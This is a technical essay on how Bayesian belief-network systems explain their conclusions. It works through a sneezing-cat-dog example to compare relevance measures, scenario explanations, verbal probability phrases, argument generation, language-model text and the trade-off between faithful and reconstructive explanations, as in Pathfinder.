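"Cold" is better than "no cold, cat, allergy" on both prior and likelihood, so the definition corrects the mistake in Pearl's criterion. But "cold, cat, allergy" has a higher likelihood than "cold" and a much lower prior, so the definition does not rank the two. The user has to decide whether a more complete account of the sneeze justifies the extra coincidence. Yuan and colleagues consider this the definition's main limitation and combine the prior and likelihood into one number.

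Their generalized Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio from the odds form of Bayes' rule, with a whole assignment x as the hypothesis:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

The most relevant explanation is the assignment with the highest factor, and it may include any number of the variables that the builder has marked as possible explanations. Adding an irrelevant detail now lowers the factor. "A cold and no dog" has the same likelihood as "a cold", but its alternative, "not x", also includes the cases in which Harry has a cold and a dog is nearby. He sneezes in those cases too, so the denominator rises and the factor falls from 12.6 to 11.5. The unseen paw marks can't change which explanation has the highest factor either. For Harry, a cold and an allergy are equally good explanations.

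Yuan and colleagues also test the method on a circuit with four gates, each of which should block the current. Current is flowing, which can happen if gate A is defective, or if B is defective along with C or D. The best complete assignment is that B and C are defective while A and D are fine. The most relevant explanation is that B and C are defective, with a factor of 42.6, and "A is defective" comes close with 39.4. The method also captures explaining away, since a fault in A has a factor of only 1.03 once B and C are known to be defective and already account for the current.

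Derks and de Waal compare the two kinds of explanation for a patient who is short of breath. The most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but it must also include values for a visit to Asia and an X-ray. The most relevant explanation is bronchitis alone, with a factor of 6.1, while no alternative reaches 2.

However, an explanation with a high factor can still be improbable. Suppose a symptom has a factor of 50 for a disease with a prior of 0.001, and a factor of 10 for a disease with a prior of 0.2. The first disease is the more relevant explanation, but its posterior is only 0.05, compared with 0.71 for the second, so a doctor who diagnosed the first disease because it was more relevant would usually be wrong.

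The factor also becomes infinite when the evidence makes an explanation certain. Once Harry hears the barking, he knows there is a dog. If the builder has marked the dog as a possible explanation, it becomes the most relevant explanation of the sneezing, the paw marks and the barking together, although a dog cannot make Harry sneeze. The builder can prevent this by leaving the dog out of the possible explanations, but the method was supposed to choose the relevant variables automatically.

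### Explaining the sneeze or explaining the belief

Chajewska and Halpern distinguish between explaining a fact by its cause and explaining a belief by the evidence for it, a distinction that affects all these methods. Wet grass doesn't explain why it rained last night, but it is a good explanation of why you believe it rained.

Pearl's criterion and its successors are used to find something that would account for Harry's sneeze. Harry may instead be asking why the network gives a cold a probability of 0.52. Neither "you have a cold" nor "you have an allergy" would answer that question. He needs to see the main possibilities in which he has a cold, the main ones in which he doesn't, and how probable they are. Henrion and Druzdzel designed their scenario-based explanations to show this.

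### Comparing several stories

The idea came from the volunteers who thought aloud about Harry's case. They rarely used numbers and relied heavily on causes, and they compared whole stories more often than they traced the evidence from event to event. A volunteer might imagine that Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and a dog caused both the marks and the barking. Comparing this story with one that has a cat and an allergy gives a rough idea of how likely the cold is.

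This strategy would give the same answer as Bayes' rule if it included every possible story. Using only a few stories gives an approximation, and overlooking a likely one can cause a serious error. Henrion and Druzdzel do not report how many volunteers took part or how many used each strategy, so their study is better evidence that people can reason with stories than that most people do.

Their program QIQ (Qualitative Interface to the Quantitative) chooses the stories itself, so that they give a reasonable picture of the probabilities. It puts causes before effects and attaches both a phrase and a number to its conclusions. Asked about the cold after the sneeze, it lists these possibilities:

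| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| For a cold: cold, no cat and hence no allergy | 0.47 |
| For a cold: other, less probable scenarios | 0.06 |
| Against a cold: no cold, a cat causing an allergy | 0.48 |

QIQ then explains why the two main scenarios are about equally probable. Having a cold is much less likely than not having one (0.08 against 0.92), but the absence of a cat is much more likely than its presence (0.9 against 0.1). Henrion and Druzdzel chose this form because they think people find it easier to compare two stories by their differences than to judge each separately. The program concludes that a cold is slightly more likely than not, at 0.52. (The printed parts add up to 0.53 because of rounding.)

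Chajewska and Halpern group these scenarios with Pearl's most probable explanation because both approaches rank stories by posterior probability. But QIQ bases its conclusion on the total probability for each side, so in Harry's case it correctly favours a cold even though the single most probable story has none. It also removes any variable that cannot affect the answer given what Harry has observed, so the unseen paw marks cannot reverse the result.

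### What the short version leaves out

QIQ keeps its explanations short with cut-offs that the user can change. Henrion and Druzdzel describe the cut-off for scenarios in two ways. In one, the program groups the least probable scenarios on each side as long as together they make up less than 15 percent of that side's probability. In the other, it lists a scenario only if it contributes more than 10 percent. Under the first rule, a reader who ignores the groups will misjudge the probability by about 4 percentage points at most. The second gives no such guarantee, because many small scenarios may together hold most of the probability.

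If Harry considered only the two scenarios that QIQ lists individually after the sneeze, he would put the probability of a cold at 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.48) = 0.49. The error is small, but it would make him think a cold slightly less likely than not. QIQ gets the right total because it includes the grouped scenarios, but it does not show what they are. Most of their probability comes from the case in which he has both a cold and an allergy.

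After all three findings, this case contributes more than 10 percent of the probability of a cold, and QIQ lists it separately. The scenarios for a cold now have rounded probabilities of 0.38, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to the printed total of 0.44, and the scenario against it has 0.56.

The cut-off for comparisons causes a bigger problem. QIQ is supposed to mention any two probabilities that differ by more than a factor of 1.2. After the sneeze, it cites only the priors of the cold and the cat to explain why the cold story is about as probable as the allergy story. It cites the same two priors after all three findings to explain why the cold story is now somewhat less probable, but the same reasons cannot account for both results.

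Multiplying the two contrasts gives (0.08 / 0.92) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 0.78. The actual ratio of the cold story to the allergy story is 0.98 after the sneeze and 0.69 after all three findings. QIQ has left out the fact that a cat sets off Harry's allergy only 80 percent of the time, which raises the ratio by a factor of 1.25. After all three findings, it has also left out the paw marks. Their probability is 0.775 with a cat and a dog but 0.55 with a dog alone, which lowers the ratio by a factor of 1.41. Both factors are above the cut-off. Harry cannot learn from this comparison why his observations changed the answer, because it omits the paw marks, which were the decisive finding. Including the probability of each finding under the two stories would correct this but make the text longer.

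### When are a few stories enough?

Henrion and Druzdzel write that many real cases seem to resemble Harry's, with two to four scenarios accounting for most of the probability. This is plausible when most of the relevant variables have one value that is much more probable than the others. Colds and cats are both uncommon in the sneeze network, so a story that needs both is improbable.

The number of variables also matters. Suppose an explanation has to cover 20 independent yes-or-no variables. If the likelier value of each has a probability of 0.99, the four most probable stories hold 84 percent of the total probability. If it is 0.9, they hold only 16 percent, so a program that printed only those four would leave out most of the probability. Evidence can help by ruling out stories, as the bark rules out every story without a dog.

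A program can also combine variables. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest treating the cat as a direct cause of sneezing, which would leave Harry with three possible stories after the sneeze instead of four. The stories would be shorter, but they would leave out the allergy, the step that connects the cat to his sneezing.

A program can still produce stories when the network contains loops, which can leave a method based on signs without an answer. The probability of a complete story is still the product of one factor for each variable, so the program can compare stories without first resolving conflicts between routes.

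Probability may be the wrong basis for choosing which scenarios to present when someone has to act on them. Henrion and Druzdzel point out that in medicine, an improbable scenario that ends in death may deserve to be listed before a more probable one with minor consequences. They suggest ranking scenarios by expected utility for such decisions. A doctor would then see a 3 percent chance of a fatal condition that would have been grouped under "other less probable scenarios" with a 10 percent cut-off.

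## Can the explanation be written in plain language?

QIQ prints a phrase beside each probability, as in "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)," because the volunteers who reasoned about Harry had rarely used numbers. A program that relies on phrases needs a rule for choosing them, and readers must take each phrase to mean roughly the probability it was chosen to express.

### Phrases for a probability

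Elsaesser (2013), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, a paper he first presented in 1987, worked out such a rule for a program that estimates whether a new chemical causes cancer. He divided the scale from 0 to 1 into eleven ranges, with one phrase for the middle and five on either side. His reason was that people can hold only about five items in short-term memory. For Harry, his rule gives these phrases:

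| Harry has observed | Probability of a cold | Phrase | Range of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.08 | highly improbable | 0.01–0.08 |
| sneezing | 0.52 | fair chance | 0.46–0.54 |
| paw marks as well | 0.27 | rather unlikely | 0.19–0.27 |
| barking as well | 0.45 | not quite even chance | 0.37–0.45 |

The phrases follow the rise and fall of the probability, but only narrowly. If the final probability had been 0.46, Harry would have read "fair chance" both after the sneeze and at the end, and might have concluded that the animals made no difference.

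QIQ lets users choose between several rules, including two from psychological studies, or enter their own. It describes an event as "unlikely" but a cause as producing its effect "rarely" or "commonly", as in "Dog as often as not (p=0.5) causes barking." In the samples that Henrion and Druzdzel print, a probability of 0.1 is "unlikely" for the cat and "very unlikely" for the other causes of paw marks. Someone who read only the words would think that these other causes were less likely than a cat.

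Henrion and Druzdzel report that people mostly agree on the order of phrases such as "unlikely" but vary considerably in the numbers they attach to them. The meaning also depends on the subject. Nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do, and a patient may understand "unlikely" differently when it refers to an antibiotic allergy than to dying in an operation. People seem to be aware of this variation, because they take somebody else's "unlikely" to cover a wider range than their own.

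Translation adds to the differences. For *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), speakers of English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic drew what each probability phrase meant to them as an icon array, a grid in which marked icons show a proportion. Only five phrases, including "almost certain" and "chances about even", showed no significant difference between any of the languages. The counterparts of "likely" and "probable" stood for lower probabilities in the other four languages than in English, in some cases below 50 percent. So if an English program calls a cold "probable", an ordinary translation could lead a reader to think Harry probably doesn't have one.

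### Phrases for a change

An explanation of reasoning also has to describe how much a finding changed a belief. Elsaesser expected the ratio between the old and new probabilities to matter. He thought a rise from 0.91 to 0.95 might be described as "slightly more likely" and one from 0.01 to 0.05 as "a great deal more likely", although both are rises of 4 percentage points. According to Lacave and Díez, his program used "a great deal more likely" whenever the probability grew at least fivefold.

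He and Max Henrion later tested this expectation in an experiment in the late 1980s, reported in *How much more probable is "much more probable"?* (Elsaesser and Henrion, 2013). They gave 19 technical staff at the research organisation MITRE pairs of probabilities, such as 5 percent revised to 1 percent. For each pair, the participants picked one of four phrases, from "a little" to "a great deal" more or less likely. The experiment tested whether each phrase corresponded to a fixed ratio of the probabilities, a fixed ratio of the odds or a fixed difference in probability.

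The difference fitted best. For increases, people switched from "a little more likely" to "somewhat more likely" at about 9 percentage points, to "quite a bit more likely" at about 18, and to "a great deal more likely" at about 32. The phrases for decreases followed a similar pattern, except at the boundary of "a great deal less likely". By this rule, the sneeze makes a cold a great deal more likely, the paw marks make it quite a bit less likely, and the bark makes it somewhat more likely.

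Even in this small group of mostly highly educated native speakers, the fitted rule agreed with only 72 percent of the participants' choices of phrase. Elsaesser and Henrion had derived the rule from those same choices, so it might do less well with new readers.

The result is a problem for programs that use weights of evidence, which measure the change in odds. A finding that raises the probability of a disease from 0.01 to 0.05 has a weight of 1.65, ten times the weight of one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.54. Most readers would call both changes "a little more likely". Using that phrase for the first finding hides its strength, but calling it "strong evidence" may lead readers to expect a probability much higher than 0.05. Elsaesser and Henrion recommend that a program be able to show the numbers behind any phrase, which removes the vagueness for readers who look at them.

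### Filling in a template

Elsaesser turned phrases into sentences using templates based on the mathematician George Pólya's patterns of plausible reasoning. In one pattern, a finding that was almost certain anyway makes a hypothesis only very slightly more credible. In another, a finding that would be hard to believe without the hypothesis makes the hypothesis far more credible.

One of Elsaesser's samples concerns a chemical in a class called the pyrrolizidines. Before the test, it is "not quite an even chance" that the chemical causes cancer. A positive result, which is "quite likely for a pyrrolizidine", makes this "somewhat more likely" and therefore "highly probable". By Elsaesser's own ranges, the probability has risen by at least 37 percentage points, an increase the MITRE staff would have called "a great deal more likely".

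The sample also has a worse problem than an ill-chosen phrase. The hypothesis and the finding cannot both be true more often than the hypothesis alone is true, so

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

"Not quite an even chance" means at most 0.45, and "quite likely" means at least 0.73. The probability after the test can therefore be at most 0.45 / 0.73 = 0.62, but "highly probable" means at least 0.82, so no set of probabilities makes all the phrases true. The template may have been meant to give the probability of a positive result for a pyrrolizidine that does cause cancer. If so, the numbers could be right, but the sentence leaves out that condition.

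BANTER, the program for training doctors, writes longer explanations. *BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman with acute abdominal pain. The prior probability of gallstones is 0.128. The program lists two important findings: guarding (tensed abdominal muscles), which alone would raise the probability to 0.175, and her age, which alone would raise it to 0.172. It then describes the paths from these findings to gallstones and gives the posterior probability based on all the evidence, 0.227.

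To choose the findings, BANTER enters each one alone and compares its effect with that of the whole evidence e. For a finding Eᵢ and a hypothesis with possible values h, it calculates

influence = Σ ln [P(h | e) / P(h)] × ln [P(h | Eᵢ) / P(h)]

The result is positive if the finding by itself moves the probabilities in the same direction as all the evidence together, and negative if it moves them the other way. The program keeps the findings whose influence is large relative to that of the most influential one. It then looks for paths, scores each by its weakest link, and shows at most five per finding. The wording comes from phrases that the builder attaches to each arrow, one for each direction, such as "influences" and "is influenced by".

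In Harry's case, BANTER would list only the sneeze, because the paw marks and the bark don't affect the probability of a cold on their own and so have an influence of zero. Harry would read that his sneezing results in a probability of 0.52 and that all the evidence results in 0.45. Both statements are true of the network, but the selection leaves out what made the difference, which is the part he wanted explained. Haddawy and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses findings that matter only in combination with others. INSITE's omission test can catch such findings.

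The fixed phrases can also present a possible cause as the actual one. For the woman with abdominal pain, BANTER generates the explanation that guarding "is caused by CHOLECYSTITIS, which is caused by GALLSTONES" (cholecystitis is an inflammation of the gallbladder). Guarding can arise in this way, so the explanation is acceptable as general medicine, but it is probably false for this woman because the probability that she has gallstones is only 0.227. The phrase "can be caused by" would have avoided the error.

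B2, a related tutoring program that Susan McRoy and colleagues described in 1996, was meant to let students ask questions in English. It could also describe the network itself in words. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020) count both BANTER and B2 among the systems with rudimentary text, and they still list proper dialogue with the user as future work. They found that most programs still filled gaps in templates, and that few developers had thoroughly tested whether the text was informative or useful. The text is usually in the present tense, which can confuse readers when the findings date from different times. BARD, the software for groups that build networks together, offers more detail than most. On request, its text covers the reliability and bias of the sources of evidence and the effect of each item of evidence on each hypothesis.

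### A second network for the reader

The same explanation may suit one reader and puzzle another. Someone who has never thought about dogs leaving paw marks won't see why a bark should matter to Harry's cold, while someone who already knows that dogs leave them will find the reminder tedious.

Ingrid Zukerman, Richard McConachy and Kevin Korb addressed this with NAG, short for "nice argument generator", which they described in papers from 1996 to 1998. NAG has two belief networks. One contains the program's beliefs about the subject, and the other contains its estimate of the reader's beliefs. The program starts with a small argument for a claim and calculates how strongly the argument supports the claim in each network. If the support is too weak in either, the program extends the argument and calculates again.

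Suppose that in the reader's network dogs never leave paw marks. After the sneeze and the paw marks, this reader should give a cold a probability of 0.23, and the bark does not change that. The inference "There is a dog, so a cold is more likely" therefore holds in the program's network but not in the reader's. The program has to add that dogs leave paw marks. If the reader already knows this, the program can leave it out without weakening the explanation. The program can therefore use the reader's network to justify each omission, which it cannot do with a fixed cut-off.

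Checking both networks also guards against arguments that persuade for bad reasons. If the reader believes that dogs always chase cats away, "the dog will have chased off any cat" may convince him that Harry has a cold. The conclusion moves in the right direction, but the sneeze network doesn't support the reason, because it treats the presence of a dog as independent of the presence of a cat until somebody sees the paw marks. Renooij points out in *Surfing the waves of explanation* that effective explanations are not always accurate. However, NAG's approach depends on how accurately the program models its reader's beliefs, and a system has very little information about a doctor using it for the first time.

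### Arguments from a support graph

Some researchers write explanations as everyday arguments, in which premises support a conclusion that can then be a premise in the next argument. A program that builds these arguments just by following the network's arrows can produce bad ones. For example, a bark is evidence of a dog, a dog makes paw marks more likely, and paw marks are evidence of a cat. Each step is true, but it doesn't follow that a bark is evidence of a cat.

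Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, avoid this by building a "support graph" before they consider any evidence. The program starts from the conclusion and adds its parents, its children, and its children's other parents as possible supporters, then looks for supporters of each of these. For each line of argument, it keeps a list of variables that must not appear again. This list prevents circular arguments and stops the program from treating a path between two causes through their shared effect as an ordinary chain.

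For Harry's cold, the supporters are the sneezing and the allergy. The allergy's supporter is the cat, the cat's supporters are the paw marks and the dog, and the dog's supporter is the barking. The dog is now linked directly to the cat, so the program has to judge the dog and the paw marks together, and the dog then correctly counts against a cat. Once Harry's observations are available, the program builds the arguments from them up to the cold. The support graph stays the same for every case with the same conclusion.

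*Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes the resulting arguments as faithful explanations for a class of networks. In work from 2019 that Hennessy and colleagues review, Jeroen Keppens turned support graphs into connected text for jurors. In his example, a jury has found a defendant not guilty and then learns of earlier convictions. The text is meant to ease the jurors' regret by arguing that these convictions do not make hard evidence of guilt more likely to exist. His program produces the text by trimming the graph's content, putting it in order and then choosing sentence structures.

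### Factor arguments

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, object that arguments from a support graph come as a single whole, so the user can't tell which finding or path contributed most. Their own method, which builds on Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, divides the reasoning into arguments and measures each of them. A factor argument is a part of the network through which evidence flows from one or more findings to the conclusion. At each step, the program uses the probability table φ that connects the premises to the next variable. If δ stands for the changes already made to the premises, the effect of the step is

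effect = Σ (φ × δ) / Σ φ

where both sums run over all the variables in the table except the one being updated.

The example comes from ASIA, a small teaching network about lung disease. A patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis, and the user asks about lung cancer. An intermediate node, "tuberculosis or cancer", is true if the patient has either disease. With the usual probabilities for this network, an abnormal X-ray has a probability of 0.98 if the node is true and 0.05 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the node is true by 19.6. Because the patient has no tuberculosis, only cancer can make the node true, so the X-ray multiplies the odds of lung cancer by the same factor, raising its probability from 0.055 to 0.53.

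The program describes each of these steps with "strongly more likely". It uses "weakly" for a change in log odds of at least 0.1, "moderately" from 0.5, "strongly" from 1 and "certainly" from 10. "Strongly" can therefore mean that the odds have grown by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 20,000. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is also "strongly more likely", although the MITRE staff would have called it "a little more likely".

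The program also decides which findings to present together. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A and B are independent, each with a 50% chance of being true. Learning either one multiplies the odds of C by 3. Presenting them as two separate arguments would imply a combined factor of 9, but A and B together make C certain, so the program combines them in one argument. It separates arguments only when multiplying their effects gives nearly the right total. The number of combinations grows so fast that Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of about 20 nodes.

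The arguments were checked against ordinary inference on seven networks with 5 to 37 nodes, with 200 random cases for each. The probabilities implied by the arguments were off by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the method usually put the cases in nearly the right order. Users in a small test found these explanations more helpful than two alternatives. But an error of 0.14 could change a doctor's decision, and it arises in the content of the explanation, before the program chooses any words.

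The sneeze network shows one way such errors can arise. The formula uses the table for sneezing but not the prior probability of an allergy, so it weights "allergy" and "no allergy" equally. The two entries for sneezing add up to 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89 with a cold and 0.90 + 0 = 0.90 without one. The sneeze then multiplies the odds of a cold by only 2.1, when the correct factor is 12.6. The program would describe a cold as "moderately more likely" and give it a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.52.

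Sevilla and colleagues have a "contrastive" template for explaining away that suits Harry's case well. Its explanation would be that if there are paw marks, there is usually a cat, but since there is a dog, he cannot be more certain of the cat. This expresses the main idea briefly, but its first claim is false in the network. In general, paw marks raise the probability of a cat from 0.10 to 0.30, so there is usually no cat even when there are paw marks. The template uses "usually" for anything that has become more likely, even if it is still improbable.

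### Language models

In 2020, Hennessy and colleagues could find no collection of written explanations for training a program to write better ones. Large language models have since made such a collection less necessary, because they can write fluent text from almost any structured input. A program could prompt a language model with the evidence, the probabilities and a list of arguments to produce a paragraph suited to a doctor or a patient.

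As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately a language model can explain a belief network's conclusions in plain language. The nearest work concerns other kinds of medical system. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), a neural network estimates the probability that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. A language model receives this probability and the five most influential features, each with its value, a score for its influence and the normal range, and writes one report for clinicians and another for patients.

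This kind of input does not include the steps from the findings to the conclusion. A language model that received only Harry's balance sheet would have to infer how the bark is relevant to a cold, just as a user would. An explanation based on the model's general knowledge might be correct but still not match the network's reasoning. To avoid this, the program would also have to supply the steps, for instance from a support graph.

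Giving a language model more information does not guarantee an accurate text. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system whose language model combines medical notes, clinical knowledge and feature scores in a narrative. The developers revised their instructions several times to stop the model inventing clinical knowledge. Despite explicit rules, it still added information that could not be derived from its input. A larger model gave more reliable results. The developers used another language model to judge the text and accept that this may introduce its own bias.

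Recent models can do some of the probability calculations themselves. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B-it had to choose between four hypotheses after one observation. Without step-by-step reasoning, it identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the wrong probabilities, and with reasoning it found the exact ones. This makes it plausible that such a model could follow the arithmetic for a network as small as Harry's. It is a test of inference, though, and a model that can calculate a posterior may still describe another program's reasoning wrongly. (Whether it describes its own reasoning truthfully is a separate problem.)

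Language models can also help build the network. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses them to supply the network's probabilities, and *ANCHOR* (2026) uses them to propose its structure as well. *ANCHOR* warns that invented structure may end up in the network. An explanation could then be faithful to the network and still mislead the user about the world.

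A belief network at least makes it possible to check what a language model writes, because a program can calculate whether a claim about the probabilities is true. Here are three sentences that a language model might write about Harry after the bark:

| Sentence | What the network shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a fair chance that he has a cold." | The probability is 0.45, but readers may take the phrase to mean more or less | Print the number |
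| "His sneezing makes a cold more likely." | True, but the sentence leaves out the paw marks and the bark | Add the missing findings |
| "The dog may have set off his allergy." | False, because only a cat can set it off | Remove the sentence |

The sentence about the dog is the most dangerous because it sounds sensible. Many people are allergic to dogs, and such allergies appear in the text used to train language models. A reader who knows about dog allergies has no reason to suspect that the network omits them. The sentence would also reverse the argument, since a dog that sets off allergies makes a cold less likely.

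To catch such sentences automatically, a program would have to translate each one into a question for the network, including the evidence it assumes. For example, "The paw marks make a cold less likely" is true only after Harry has sneezed. Some useful sentences cannot be translated. The language model might add that cats spread allergens through their saliva, which is true and helps Harry understand why a cat could make him sneeze. But the sneeze network contains nothing about saliva, so a strict check would remove this sentence along with the false one about the dog.

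## Must an explanation follow the system's own computation?

A sentence about the allergens in cat saliva might help Harry, but the sneeze network used no such fact to reach 0.45. Builders of expert systems have disagreed about whether such a sentence belongs in an explanation. Some wanted explanations to present only the program's own knowledge and reasoning, while others had the program generate a separate account for the reader. Pathfinder's developers changed how the program reasoned so that users could follow its actual reasoning.

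### Reporting what the program did

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, call their first requirement fidelity, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if users are to trust it. A program should therefore generate its explanations from the same knowledge that it uses to solve problems. Sentences that a programmer wrote in advance are not enough, because the system changes and nobody can guarantee that the sentences still match it. BANTER's phrases fail this requirement, since a builder can change an arrow's probabilities and forget to change the phrase attached to it.

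Several of their other requirements make an explanation easier to understand. The text should follow the patterns people use when they explain things and take account of what the user knows and wants. The program should also answer follow-up questions and try a different explanation if the first one fails. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on the same project, later listed understandability as a separate requirement alongside fidelity.

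A program can meet both requirements if it already reasons in terms that its users know. One system from this project advises programmers on improving Lisp code. It recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF, because SETQ can store a value only in a simple variable, while SETF can store one in any "generalized variable". The knowledge base contains many other differences between the two commands, but the system gives this one because it bears on the user's goal of making the program easier to maintain. The system's record of what this user knows does not include generalized variables, so the system adds a definition.

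Belief networks are harder to explain this way because the steps of the computation are not steps that a user would take. In Pearl's method, for example, each node sends its neighbours pairs of numbers, one for the case in which some variable is true and one for the case in which it is false. These are the messages that lead from the bark to the cold:

| From | To | Variable | If true | If false |
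|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking | Dog | Dog | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog | Paw marks | Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Paw marks | Cat | Cat | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| Cat | Allergy | Cat | 0.135 | 0.865 |
| Allergy | Sneezing | Allergy | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| Sneezing | Cold | Cold | 0.910 | 0.097 |

The program multiplies the last pair by the priors of 0.08 and 0.92, which gives 0.073 for a cold and 0.090 for no cold, so the probability of a cold is 0.45.

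A programmer could use this table to find a bug, but it would probably mislead a physician. The fourth row seems to give the probability of a cat as 0.135, but after the bark that probability is 0.62. The message from the cat to the allergy leaves out the sneezing because the program accounts for it at a later step and would otherwise count it twice. A log can therefore record the computation accurately and still mislead a reader about the model.

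A program that adds up joint probabilities instead would log sixteen products, twelve of them zero and the other four between 0.00006 and 0.0026. If these logs served as explanations, a hospital that replaced one program with the other would get completely different explanations from the same medical knowledge and evidence. The explanations would also be very long for a real system such as Pathfinder, whose network came to hold more than 14,000 probabilities, according to Heckerman and colleagues.

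Moore and Paris say an explanation should reflect both the system's knowledge and its reasoning. These are hard to separate in a rule-based program, which reasons by applying the rules it stores. In a belief network they are separate, because the stored probabilities and the evidence determine the posterior, and the program can calculate it by any method that gives the right answer.

### Writing a separate account

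Even a trace that is easy to read may not give users the reasons they want. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout pointed out that translating a program's code into English can show what the program did but not why that was reasonable. The programmer needed the reasons only while writing the program, so they never became part of the code. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN's rules. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer writes the consulting program from a set of facts and principles about the subject. XPLAIN can then use the record of how it wrote each step to justify that step, so it gives reasons while staying faithful to what the program does.

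Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, accept a looser connection between an explanation and the system's own computation. They argue that most explanation facilities offer little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suits the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treat explanation as a difficult problem in its own right and use a separate program to solve it.

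This approach is called reconstructive explanation. After the expert system reaches its conclusion, the explainer looks for a line of reasoning from the findings to that conclusion that a reader can follow. It can use the expert system's reasoning as a guide, but it also has its own knowledge of the subject, and it may leave out steps, reorder them or add new ones. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a program that goes further, explaining plans for machining parts on a lathe without using any trace of how the planner found them.

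People often explain a conclusion without retracing how they reached it. A mathematician may find a proof after weeks of false starts and then publish only a direct argument. Readers don't consider this dishonest, because they want to know why the theorem is true and can check the argument for themselves.

Most methods for explaining belief networks are also partly reconstructive. The four-step account from the bark to the cold uses signs, which neither of the two programs above calculates. INSITE's omission test reruns the network with a finding left out, a step that was not part of reaching the conclusion.

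The main objection is that a separate account may justify a conclusion that the system reached for other reasons. Suppose the builder of the sneeze network typed 0.8 instead of 0.08 for the prior of a cold. After the sneeze, the paw marks and the bark, the program gives a cold a probability of 0.97. An explainer with some general medical knowledge might then write:

"Harry is sneezing, which is a common symptom of a cold. The paw marks suggested a cat, and so an allergy, but there is a dog that could have made them. He probably has a cold."

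The paragraph is persuasive, but it defends a result caused by a typing error. It doesn't mention that the program gave a cold a probability of 80 percent before Harry sneezed. A user who was suspicious of 0.97 might well accept it after reading this explanation. The message log has its faults, but its final step would show the priors of 0.8 and 0.2, and a careful reader could notice them there.

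### Changing the reasoning to suit the explanation

If a program's reasoning is too hard to explain and a separate account might be false, the builder can try to simplify the reasoning. Pathfinder's makers did this for the program's questions to pathologists about the features of a lymph node.

The first version of Pathfinder used rules and asked its questions in a fixed order. That would have been easy to report, but Heckerman and colleagues write that it frustrated their expert, Bharat Nathwani, because many of the questions had nothing to do with telling apart the diseases still under consideration. Later versions chose questions by how much information the answer would provide. The standard measure, for a feature with possible results f and a list of diseases dᵢ, is

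information = Σ P(f) × Σ P(dᵢ | f) × log₂ [P(dᵢ | f) / P(dᵢ)]

The inner sum is the same cross-entropy that INSITE uses, in bits instead of nats. It measures how much one result would change the probabilities of the diseases, and the outer sum averages this over the possible results.

*Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that straightforward use of decision theory could lead to behaviour that users found confusing or counterintuitive, even though choosing the question with the highest score is a sensible rule. The program always worked with distinctions between individual diseases, the finest it had, whereas pathologists tended to think about broader categories and preferred to move from one part of the problem to the next in a particular order.

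Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues had taken up this problem in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation* (1986). They wanted to manage the complexity of the information-based strategy so that the program could justify its advice. They interviewed several pathologists and learned that experts diagnose in stages, first deciding between groups of similar diseases and then working at increasing levels of detail. The revised program could do the same. By 1989 users could choose between several ways of grouping the diseases. *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1989) describes this as guiding the program's calculations with "strategic scripts" that physicians already know.

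A small made-up case shows what the program gains and loses. Four diseases are equally probable, and the pathologist can look for feature X or feature Y:

| Disease | Type | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | benign | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | malignant | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | malignant | 0 | 0.9 |

X provides 1 bit of information, because either result rules out two of the four diseases. Y provides only 0.53 bits, so a program that maximises information asks about X. But the only explanation it can give is that X separates A and C from B and D. A pathologist trying to find out whether the patient has cancer will wonder why that matters, since looking for X leaves the chance of a malignant disease at one half. A program that works with groups of diseases asks about Y, and can explain that Y helps to tell malignant diseases from benign ones.

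In general, the information that a feature provides about the disease is the sum of two parts:

information about the disease = information about the group + information about the disease within its group

For X this is 0 + 1, and for Y it is 0.53 + 0. The program ignores the second part while it is deciding between groups, so here its first question yields 0.47 bits less than it could have. This loss disappears if the pathologist goes on to check both features, because she ends up with the same probabilities whichever she checked first. Grouping makes a consultation longer only when the better question would have made another one unnecessary, and less accurate only when she stops before answering a question that mattered.

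### What did grouping cost Pathfinder?

*Update on the Pathfinder Project* does not quantify the disadvantage of grouping questions, such as the number of extra questions per case. For another purpose, the Pathfinder team compared versions of the system by the expected harm from their diagnoses, measured in micromorts, and they could have compared grouped and ungrouped questions the same way. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, and Nathwani valued avoiding one at $20.

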